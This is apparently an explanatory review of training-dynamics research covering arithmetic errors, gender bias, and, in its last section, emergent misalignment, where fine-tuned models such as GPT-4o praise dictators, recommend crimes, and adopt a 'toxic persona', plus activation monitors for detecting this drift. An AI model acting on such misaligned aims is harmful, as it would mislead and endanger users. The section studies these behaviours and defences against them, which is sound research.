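Llama3-8B solved 97 per cent of the additions, 96 per cent of the subtractions, 92 per cent of the divisions and 84 per cent of the multiplications. The researchers considered whether it made mistakes because too few neurons matched the problem or because the matching neurons added too little to the score of the right answer. In the table above, if the neuron for the tens digit failed to respond to "226 − 68", nothing would separate 158 from 168 or 178.

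Researchers compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of them did not cause the errors. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on those problems, and the researchers concluded that weak contributions were the main reason for the failures.

This is weak evidence. With 50 problems in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2 standard deviations. A difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations could easily be due to chance, and the observed difference was slight. It could also reflect a different mix of operations in the two groups, because the model is worse at multiplication than at addition.

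The main problem is that the finding nearly restates the error, and a larger sample would not fix this. The model gives a wrong answer when another number scores higher than the right one, so a low score for the right one is unsurprising. The comparison did not include the votes for the number the model gave, or any ablations to test whether a wrong answer would become right. It also did not identify a class of problems on which the model predictably fails, so it does not explain a systematic error.

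### The same heuristics at earlier checkpoints

To study how the behaviour developed during training, Nikankin and colleagues used the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Step 23,000 was the earliest of these checkpoints at which the model was reasonably good at arithmetic.

The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. The researchers counted a neuron as present at an earlier checkpoint only if it matched the same heuristic there as at the end. This excludes neurons that matched a different heuristic earlier, but it also means that when a heuristic moved from one neuron to another, the second neuron was counted as new. Some of the gradual growth may therefore reflect heuristics moving between neurons.

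Other heuristic neurons were present midway through training and later became vestigial, but they contributed less to performance. At each checkpoint, the neurons that also belonged to the final set accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution.

The researchers also tested whether a different mechanism had done the arithmetic earlier in training. At each checkpoint, they took 50 correctly answered problems for each operation and ablated heuristic neurons that matched them. Ablating 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint, while ablating randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They therefore found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced, at least from step 23,000 onward. Many of Pythia's features form long before then, so another mechanism could have formed and disappeared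 before that step.

The analysis of errors used Llama3-8B, while the analysis of training checkpoints used Pythia. The ablations at each checkpoint included only problems that Pythia had answered correctly, so a neuron that pushed the model towards wrong answers could have formed at any time without affecting the results. Pythia made many mistakes that could have been studied. In the same test format, the finished model solved 30 per cent of the additions and only 4 per cent of the subtractions. A problem like 226 − 68 illustrates the mechanism well in Llama, but Pythia would probably get it wrong.

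### Other accounts of how models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) later described the same computation differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, arguing that language models do use the rotation method. They studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Each model represented a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a helix. When they replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with the values predicted by a fitted helix, the model recovered most of its preference for the right answer.

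"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found weaker evidence in Llama3.1-8B and suggests that this model also uses other methods. Its experiments could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines the two numbers into their sum, so the rotation is partly inferred from what comes before and after that step.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that models work out each digit of an answer separately. They looked in Llama 3 for groups of neurons sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds, then copied one group's activations from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the units group from the second sum into the first should change only the last digit and give 573. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed exactly as expected in 51 per cent of sums for the units group, 33 per cent for the tens group and 68.5 per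 cent for the hundreds group. However, the groups were large, covering about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer on average.

These accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that detects a number's remainder after division by 5 has a response that repeats every 5 numbers, and it also helps determine the last digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, though they base this on a small qualitative analysis. Nikankin and colleagues regard repeating features as part of a wider collection of heuristics. All three groups worked out the mechanism mainly from problems the models solved.

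### Answers that are wrong by ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark also analysed the 19.5 per cent of sums that GPT-J got wrong. When the wrong answer was a number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9 per cent.

Missed carries are probably not the main reason GPT-J sometimes gives an answer that is 10 too low. Forgetting to carry the 1 can cause this error, as when someone adds 27 + 35 and gets 52 instead of 62. But the units digits were not significantly more likely to add up to more than 10 in these errors than in GPT-J's other errors.

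The circles offer a better explanation. Suppose that each circle scores the candidates by cosine, as in modular addition, and that all four count equally:

| Candidate | Circle of 2 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong by 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Wrong by 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Wrong by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

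An answer that is wrong by 10 matches the correct answer on three of the four circles, so a little noise could give it a higher score than the correct answer. GPT-J's scores tended to rise and fall every 10 numbers. They also fell overall as the numbers got larger, which could explain why the model's answers were more often too low than too high.

This is the most specific account of an arithmetic error in any of these studies, because it predicts the size of the mistake and its usual direction. It does not pass the mechanism test, because the researchers did not remove the slope or strengthen the circle of 100 to see whether the errors disappeared. They also did not study how the circles formed during training. A faulty heuristic for the tens digit could produce many of the same answers. Sums just above 100 might help distinguish the two explanations. If the right answer is 102, a mistake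 in the tens digit alone could give 112 or 192 but not 92, which also differs in the hundreds digit.

### Repairing wrong answers

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, intervened on wrong answers. They gave three Llama models the same problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Llama-3-8B solved 97 per cent of the multiplications when they were written as code, 75 per cent as symbols and 65 per cent as word problems.

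The researchers first identified heuristic neurons that were important in all three formats. Then they took problems that a model had solved in one format and failed in another, and copied these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying those of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that a model mostly fails in one format because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because it uses a different circuit.

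The result shows that these neurons can determine whether the model answers correctly, but it is weaker evidence about where the error began. The copied activations came from late layers of a run that had already reached the right answer, so they may only have carried that answer across. The fault could lie earlier, for instance in the heads that bring the two numbers to the last position. Naganna and colleagues had also found the shared neurons using correctly answered problems, and they did not look at checkpoints.

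*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) traces some arithmetic errors to the embedding, the list of values with which a model begins processing a token. The study trained probes to read a number from its embedding. Wrong additions and subtractions often involved a number that the probe misread. Changing such embeddings to fit the pattern of the others improved the models' arithmetic, which is evidence that the embeddings contributed to the errors. These errors are systematic if problems containing a particular number tend to go wrong. The study included OLMo 2, and that model's checkpoints could show whether an irregular embedding was irregular from the start of training.

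### Numbers in the training text

A number's embedding may be irregular because the number is rare in the training text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that GPT-J was more accurate on problems containing numbers that appeared more often in its training data. Biderman and colleagues followed this effect through Pythia's checkpoints. They asked the models to multiply numbers from 0 to 99 by numbers from 1 to 50, and compared accuracy when the first number was among the most common tenth with accuracy when it was among the least common tenth. With four solved examples in the prompt, the gap for the 12-billion-weight model widened from 13 percentage points at step 13,000 to 47 at step 65,000 and 76 at the end of training. The gap for the one-billion-weight model grew only from 8 to 13 points.

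In the larger models, a systematic error became more pronounced during training. The cause is uncertain because common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. No one has connected this change to particular neurons.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the training text to find out how models learn useful representations of numbers. They trained models with 300 million parameters, used probes to read the last digit of each number from its embedding, and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was 85 with ordinary text. It fell to 29 when they swapped the numbers in each passage with those from another, and to about 0 when they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies. Models therefore need to see numbers in meaningful contexts, not just often. With ordinary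 text, the representations improved smoothly during training. The experiment passes the cause test for these representations, but it did not examine arithmetic mistakes.

### Tracing one error in one model

Pythia-6.9B would be a good model for combining the two kinds of study. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added a short instruction to the prompt, it solved 77 per cent of additions of two numbers below 100, so it got over 2,000 of the 10,000 possible problems wrong. A researcher could pick out a predictable group of these mistakes, such as answers that are wrong by 10, and set half aside for testing.

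For each remaining mistake, the researcher would measure how much more a neuron contributes to the score of the model's answer than to the score of the right one. A neuron that contributes equally to the scores of 62 and 52 cannot explain why the model chose 52. The researcher would then ablate the neurons that most favour the wrong answers. If a neuron should have activated but did not, the researcher would instead set its activation to its usual level for similar problems. If the account is right, these changes should correct the mistakes set aside for testing without making right answers wrong.

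Repeating the same interventions at earlier checkpoints, including those before step 23,000, would show when these neurons began to affect the answers. If the mistakes appeared as neurons favouring the wrong number formed, the model would have learned a faulty heuristic. If the mistakes were there from the start and faded only where other neurons became strong enough, the remaining mistakes would be ones those neurons were still too weak to correct.

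To test the cause, the researcher could resume training from an earlier checkpoint on altered text, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns. If the mistakes were concentrated on rare numbers, the new text could include more passages that use those numbers meaningfully. A second run would instead add the same number of passages about common numbers, to separate the effect of the rare numbers from that of extra practice.

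## Gender bias in a small language model

No rule determines how strongly a language model should associate "nurse" with women, as the rules of arithmetic determine the answer to a sum. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tracked such associations through training. They define bias as a systematic deviation from a norm, and their norm is that a model should associate an occupation equally strongly with both genders.

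Their model is an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. It processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. They trained it on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia for 40 epochs, and repeated the run with three seeds. They saved checkpoints most often during the first epoch, when the model was changing fastest.

### One value for gender

The researchers began with 82 pairs of words that have a gender by definition, such as "son" and "daughter". At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell the male words from the female ones by their embeddings, and tested it on held-out words. The classifier was right about 85 per cent of the time after the first epoch and 93 per cent after the third.

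They then looked for where the embedding stored this information. One of its values, which they call the gender unit, was useless on its own at first, but after about four epochs it was enough to classify 90 per cent of the words correctly. Over the same period, a classifier given every value except this one became less accurate. The model had concentrated most of the information about gender in the gender unit, although some remained elsewhere.

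Van der Wal and colleagues divide this development into three phases. In the formation phase, roughly the first 30 per cent of epoch 1, the unit that carried the most information about gender kept changing, and none of the early candidates was the final one. In the consolidation phase, until about epoch 3, the embeddings gradually reorganised around the final gender unit. In the specialisation phase, the signal grew stronger. Only the choice of unit was at all abrupt. The accuracy curves rise smoothly, so these are convenient divisions rather than phase changes like the one that produces induction heads.

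The gender unit mainly separated female words from all other words, rather than encoding the two genders as opposites. The remaining values mainly picked out male words. This fits earlier evidence that language models default to male and predict a female word only when the text contains a cue for one.

### From gendered words to occupations

To measure bias, the researchers found the direction *g* that best separated 18 clearly gendered words. The bias of an occupation with embedding *w* is then

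bias = *g* · *w*

which is positive on the male side and negative on the female side. In an invented example with two values per word, let *g* be (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding of "nurse" be (−1, −0.5). The bias is −0.6 − 0.4, or −1.

A second measure was meant to capture the model's behaviour. It uses 276 sentence templates, such as "A ___ is playing the guitar", and compares the model's final internal state for three versions of each:

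bias = average of (similarity to the "man" version − similarity to the "woman" version)

If the "nurse" version has a similarity of 0.5 to the "man" version and 0.8 to the "woman" version, that template contributes −0.3. The score measures behaviour only in a loose sense, because it does not use the words the model predicts.

Bias in the embeddings for 54 occupations grew fastest in the first half of epoch 1 and levelled off in the last 20 epochs. By the end of training, its correlation with the second measure was about 0.6. "Nurse" moved to the female side earlier than "receptionist", perhaps because "nurse" occurs 783 times in the training text and "receptionist" 66.

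The researchers also compared the bias of each occupation with two properties of the text. One was how often the occupation occurs. The other was whether it tends to appear near male or female words:

ln(share of male words that have the occupation nearby / share of female words that do)

In the formation phase, frequency was the best predictor of bias. Frequency then mattered less, and the words that appear near an occupation mattered more. The correlation between the model's bias and the actual proportions of men and women in each job in the United States also rose, to about 0.4. The model had no access to labour statistics, so it must have learned this pattern from the text. These are all correlations, and the researchers did not test them by changing the training text.

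### Removing gender from the embeddings

The researchers changed the embeddings of the trained model. If *g* has length 1, subtracting (*g* · *w*) × *g* from a word's embedding *w* removes the part along the gender direction. In the example, "nurse" moves from (−1, −0.5) to (−0.4, 0.3), and its bias becomes zero. A new classifier can usually still separate male from female words along another direction, so the researchers repeated the procedure up to ten times.

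After three rounds, the second measure of bias had fallen considerably and the model still predicted text almost as well as before. More rounds made its predictions worse. The procedure worked much better at epoch 40, when it reduced the average bias to just above 0.01, than at epoch 1. This would make sense if the model represented gender in fewer places by then.

Stopping after the first round could have replaced one bias with another. In the embeddings, that round greatly reduced the bias of female-associated occupations but increased that of male-associated ones, probably because the first direction it removed was mostly the gender unit. On the second measure, it mainly reduced male bias, which the researchers cannot explain.

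Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representation of gender causes the bias. Their experiment supports this, but less strongly than it seems to, because they altered the embeddings of all words, including "man" and "woman". Making those two embeddings more alike also makes the "man" and "woman" versions of each sentence more alike, which moves the measure closer to zero regardless of what the model has learned about nurses. Altering only the embeddings of occupation words would have better tested whether their position causes the bias.

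### Errors against a norm

Most of the mistakes in earlier sections count as mistakes by the standard of the training objective. A model that writes "are" after "The key to the cabinets" usually pays for it with a higher loss. Gender bias can lower the loss. Suppose that, after "The nurse said that", the training text continues with "she" 90 per cent of the time and "he" the rest:

| Model's probability of "she" | Average loss | Compared with the text | Compared with equal treatment |
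|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | Too low | Unbiased |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | Accurate | Biased |
| 0.97 | 0.38 | Exaggerated | More biased |

Training pushes the model away from the first row and towards the second. A researcher who searches the checkpoints for the moment something went wrong may find only that the model got better at predicting text. The structure that causes the bias may also let the model use "she" correctly after "my sister".

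In the third row, by contrast, the model is more biased than its own training data. Biderman and colleagues describe such amplification as one of the best-established findings about bias in deep learning. *The Birth of Bias* did not test for it. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the gender associations in the training text of the 7-billion-weight OLMo model with those in its output. According to a summary by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), the base model amplified the biases in its data, and later instruction tuning reduced some disparities but preserved the stereotypes.

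In Gadhia and colleagues' results, which gender the model favours can depend on the norm used to measure bias. They prompted OLMo 3 to write stories about workers without mentioning the workers' gender. They tested the base model and the model after each of three further stages of training, known together as post-training. For all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations, women made up a larger share of the workers in the stories than of the occupation's US workforce. If women hold 20 per cent of the jobs in an occupation and appear in 40 per cent of the stories, the model favours women by the standard of the workforce but men by the standard of equal treatment.

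Each stage of post-training increased this tendency. After the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 76 per cent. Carpenters and mechanics were still nearly always men. The text used for the first stage doesn't explain the change, because it contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. Part of the first increase might come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person opening while the other versions followed an instruction.

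Some tests avoid the dispute over norms because the sentence states the person's gender. If a text reads "The woman is a plumber", a model that represents the plumber as male has made a mistake.

### Do the phases recur?

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) used sentences like this to repeat much of the earlier study with a Dutch version of BERT that they trained on 508 books. Their classifier's accuracy levelled off at about 92 per cent around epoch 20. The model's general loss had dropped suddenly just before then, so the improvement may not have been specific to gender.

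Klein and colleagues found no gender unit. The best single value gave an accuracy of 77 per cent, and removing it made almost no difference. This may be because a transformer spreads the information out, or because they measured the model's final layer, where each word's representation depends on its sentence, rather than the embeddings it starts from.

The asymmetry recurred, with information about male words spread widely and information about female words concentrated in fewer places. When a sentence described a woman in a typically male job and used the unmarked Dutch job title, the classifier placed the job on the female side only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when the title had a female ending. These figures come from the finished model. Klein and colleagues did not intervene on it, so the figures show what a classifier can read from the representations, not what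 the model would predict.

Studies of larger models have mostly followed behaviour alone. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured bias in the PolyPythia runs. Between about steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. If male words are more common in the Pile, their frequency could explain this preference, as frequency made these models prefer "is" to "are". Scores on a broader test of stereotypes also rose around then, but less sharply, and they varied so much that the researchers suspect the test is unreliable.

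Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, found a much later change in the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. They gave it sentences that made a person's gender clear and asked it for that gender. After about step 80,000, it became more accurate when the answer was "male" than when it was "female". They calculate that stopping training there would have reduced the gap by 92.5 per cent and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7 per cent. Their five repetitions changed only the order of the answer options, so the late change could be peculiar to one training run. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) also reports that bias tends to be more pronounced late in training.

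The effect of model size is also unclear. Patel and colleagues found that the large Pythia model assumed a gender more often than a small one when the sentence gave none, whereas *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that larger BERT models were less biased in the tasks they were applied to. None of these studies reproduces the three phases. The more consistent findings are that models learn about gender early in training and default to male.

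*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identified neurons linked to social bias in a larger model, OLMo 3, and found that their distribution barely changed across eight post-training checkpoints. It infers that the model acquired them mostly in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, but it did not examine any checkpoints from that stage. Gadhia and colleagues found that the behaviour of the same family of models changed substantially during post-training. These findings can both be true if post-training alters how the model uses these neurons, or if the two studies measured different kinds of bias.

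### Changing the pronouns during training

*The Birth of Bias* passes the history test for the representation of gender. It only partly passes the mechanism test because of the problem with altering every word. It does not pass the cause test because the researchers never changed the training data, objective or schedule.

Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the data used late in the training of a different model, the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia. The model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones, so its bias was still easy to change late in training. But a late correction is weak evidence about how the bias arose, and replacing pronouns everywhere also made "she" more common overall.

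Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) made a narrower change much earlier. They asked two OLMo 2 models which person the pronoun meant in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They selected cases where a model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not. They then swapped the stereotyped pronouns only in documents that mentioned those professions, and retrained from earlier checkpoints. The smaller model was retrained from step 5,500 to 6,000 and the larger one from step 2,000 to 2,150.

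Bias was lower in both models than after retraining on the original text, for both typically male and typically female professions. Because the rest of the text and its order stayed the same, this is good evidence that pronouns in documents about a profession contribute to the bias. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that pronouns are not the only cause, and the experiment does not show whether the effect would last until the end of training.

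Neither group examined the retrained models' internals. The swapped pronouns may have moved the professions' embeddings along a gender direction, as *The Birth of Bias* would suggest, or left the embeddings unchanged and altered how later layers choose between two people in a sentence.

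## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

A few hundred steps of retraining were enough to change how OLMo 2 assigned pronouns to professions. Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, can have much wider effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. A model that gives harmful answers or expresses malicious aims is called misaligned, and the researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

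This is a convenient case for tracing a behaviour through checkpoints. The behaviour is clearly unwanted, and fine-tuning often lasts only a few dozen or a few hundred steps, so researchers can save a checkpoint at every step. They also know part of the cause because they produced the behaviour deliberately, whereas developers have discovered other unwanted behaviours only in released models. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. The puzzle is why fine-tuning on code should affect answers on unrelated subjects.

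To measure misalignment, researchers ask a model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The results depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight questions picked afterwards, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

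### One direction for many subjects

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting by fine-tuning small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Researchers call these deliberately spoiled models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent.

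Turner and colleagues left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small addition to them. The smallest version consists of two lists of numbers, *A* and *B*, attached to a single layer. For an input *x*, it changes that layer's output by

change = *s* × (*A* · *x*) × *B*

where *s* is a fixed scale. *A* determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, but the change always lies along *B*. If *A* · *x* is 0.5 for a question about medicine and 2 for one about politics, the second change is four times as large and points the same way. An adapter this simple can still make a model misaligned on many subjects.

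Soligo and colleagues found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. They then steered an ordinary model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it wrote, which made it misaligned. They also removed the direction from many separately fine-tuned models, much as *The Birth of Bias* removed gender from embeddings, and those models became more aligned.

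Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads that write to such a direction. They fine-tuned a model with three billion weights on each of the three kinds of bad advice and ranked its heads separately each time. Three heads made the top five in all three models. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

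| Fine-tuned on | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the behaviour, although it comes from only nine questions, and more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained. The researchers did not examine fine-tuning checkpoints.

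### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out what these directions represent. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text. They then used 44 questions to compare each feature's activation before and after fine-tuning, and steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most.

The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts for a model to play a character with no rules. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Several other features with strong effects responded to sarcasm.

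These results suggest an explanation for the broad misalignment. A model learns to represent many kinds of character in order to predict text written by or about many kinds of people. Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen the representation of a character who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss, and that character would also behave badly on other subjects. In support of this, OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning after reinforcement learning had rewarded them for bad answers. The reward was only a score for each answer, so this training gave the models no examples of such a character to copy.

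The OpenAI study mostly compared models before and after fine-tuning, so it explains the mechanism of misalignment much better than how it developed during training. One experiment suggests that the internal change can come before any visible misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on data with different proportions of bad examples. With 5 per cent bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up between 25 and 75 per cent of the data, depending on the subject. However, this experiment compared separate finished models rather than successive checkpoints of one model.

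Crosscoders can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but the usual kind devotes most of its features to what the two versions have in common. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss term that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two versions. In models fine-tuned on bad advice, they found one feature that controlled misalignment and another that controlled refusals. Steering the original model with the misalignment feature made it misaligned too, so fine-tuning had not created the ability to answer this way.

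Crosscoders sometimes find differences that do not exist, so Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model. For every feature, one copy's share of the total decoder norm was between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both. When they compared the original and fine-tuned models, the misalignment feature clearly stood out. It was better at causing misalignment in the original model than at suppressing it in the fine-tuned one, which may mean that fine-tuning also changed something else.

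### A disputed phase change

Turner and colleagues reported that a small adapter's direction turned abruptly during training. To measure this, they took the adapter's list of numbers, *v*, at step *t* and compared it with the lists from five steps earlier and five steps later:

turn at step *t* = cosine of the angle between (*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ) and (*v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ)

Suppose *v* is (1, 0) at step 195 and (2, 0) at step 200. If it reaches (3, 0) at step 205, it has kept going straight and the measure is −1. If it moves to (2, 1), it has turned 90 degrees and the measure is 0. A complete reversal gives 1.

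According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that models of several sizes and families learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps. The change was visible in the adapter's weights and in how misalignment responded to scaling. This resembles the phase change in which induction heads form during pretraining, but on a much smaller scale. The same paper describes a study in which Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the training data push on the weights, had peaked. The internal signal and the behaviour therefore need not change at the same time, even in work that supports a phase change.

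In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the turn. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then good financial advice, then the risky advice again. They saved the adapter every five steps and tested the model's answers every 25. The measure spiked at step 200 of the first stage, but the spike did not match the rise in misalignment. In the later stages, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

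This counts against the idea that the turn marks the origin of misalignment, but the replication used one model and mainly one dataset. Rao and colleagues also compared the spike in the smallest adapter with misalignment scores from runs with a larger adapter, though they report that the measure was uninformative for both. They did see a sudden turn in the first stage, so the dispute is mainly about whether such a turn is related to behaviour. To settle it, someone could take the adapter from just before the turn, add the later direction and test whether the model becomes misaligned.

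The same replication cast doubt on how easily misalignment can be undone. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on good examples for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with correct health advice. Rao and colleagues at first got a similar result, with their model recovering after only 40 good examples and staying aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

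They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The original recovery had therefore depended partly on a superficial difference in length. They did not repeat the OpenAI experiment, so length may not explain its results.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

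Schreiber and Goldstein studied behaviour at checkpoints without looking inside the models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, which let them separate the effect of the insecure code from the general damage fine-tuning can do. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code and how it completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it.

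Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of the runs that the researchers tried, and three more did so in one run. For these seven cases, the researchers found the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code copy:

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 100% |
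| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long and that developers can often avoid it by stopping early. Stopping early is simple and doesn't require understanding the mechanism.

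DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly the whole task after a fifth of the run and became misaligned soon afterwards, so "too long" is a slightly misleading description of its training. A checkpoint also counts as safe if the test fails to detect a difference, and in GPT-4o the toxic persona feature grew before misalignment was detectable. Visible misalignment followed most of the visible learning in the checkpoints, but its internal causes may have formed earlier.

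Early stopping also failed on a different task, giving reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6 per cent of the task, and none reached 90 per cent while remaining aligned. Bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the harmful answers in the test, so learning the task may be almost the same as becoming misaligned. The result also shows that the low rate of misalignment with insecure code, where only models above 200 billion weights were consistently affected, does not hold for every task.

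GPT-4o's fine-tuning service does not give customers access to checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default. The model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task, and the gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale. This shows that the training settings are part of the cause. But a lower learning rate also moves the weights less overall, so it may work for the same reason as stopping early.

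In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection between learning and misalignment. In most of their experiments, models became steadily more misaligned as the loss on the bad examples fell. The researchers also tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, to look for a run that learned the advice equally well but was clearly better aligned. On more than 200 test questions, the largest difference in alignment between equally well-trained runs was only about 2 to 5 points out of 100.

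The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model may write insecure code almost every time by step 8, but its loss can keep falling as it becomes more confident and learns the style of the examples. Misalignment could follow the loss closely and still appear after the measured skill has levelled off. Fine-tuning on the financial advice may also work more like fine-tuning on the medical advice than on code.

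### Monitoring the drift

A developer who wants to stop early needs to know when misalignment is about to appear. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to predict this from the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction:

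drift = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · trait direction

The monitor was fitted on some datasets to relate the seven drifts to the rate of misaligned answers, then tested on others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Among 468 checkpoints, the monitor missed about 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 251 safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged the danger at or before the checkpoint where the model crossed the threshold.

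The test was easier than these figures suggest, because a third of the checkpoints came from a dataset that never made the models dangerous and generally caused little drift. Harmless fine-tuning can also cause drift. In two of the four models, training on mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the drift reached its full size by step 10 and no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. The monitor may be useful as a warning, but the drift it measures correlates with misalignment and may not cause it.

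### Before the first step

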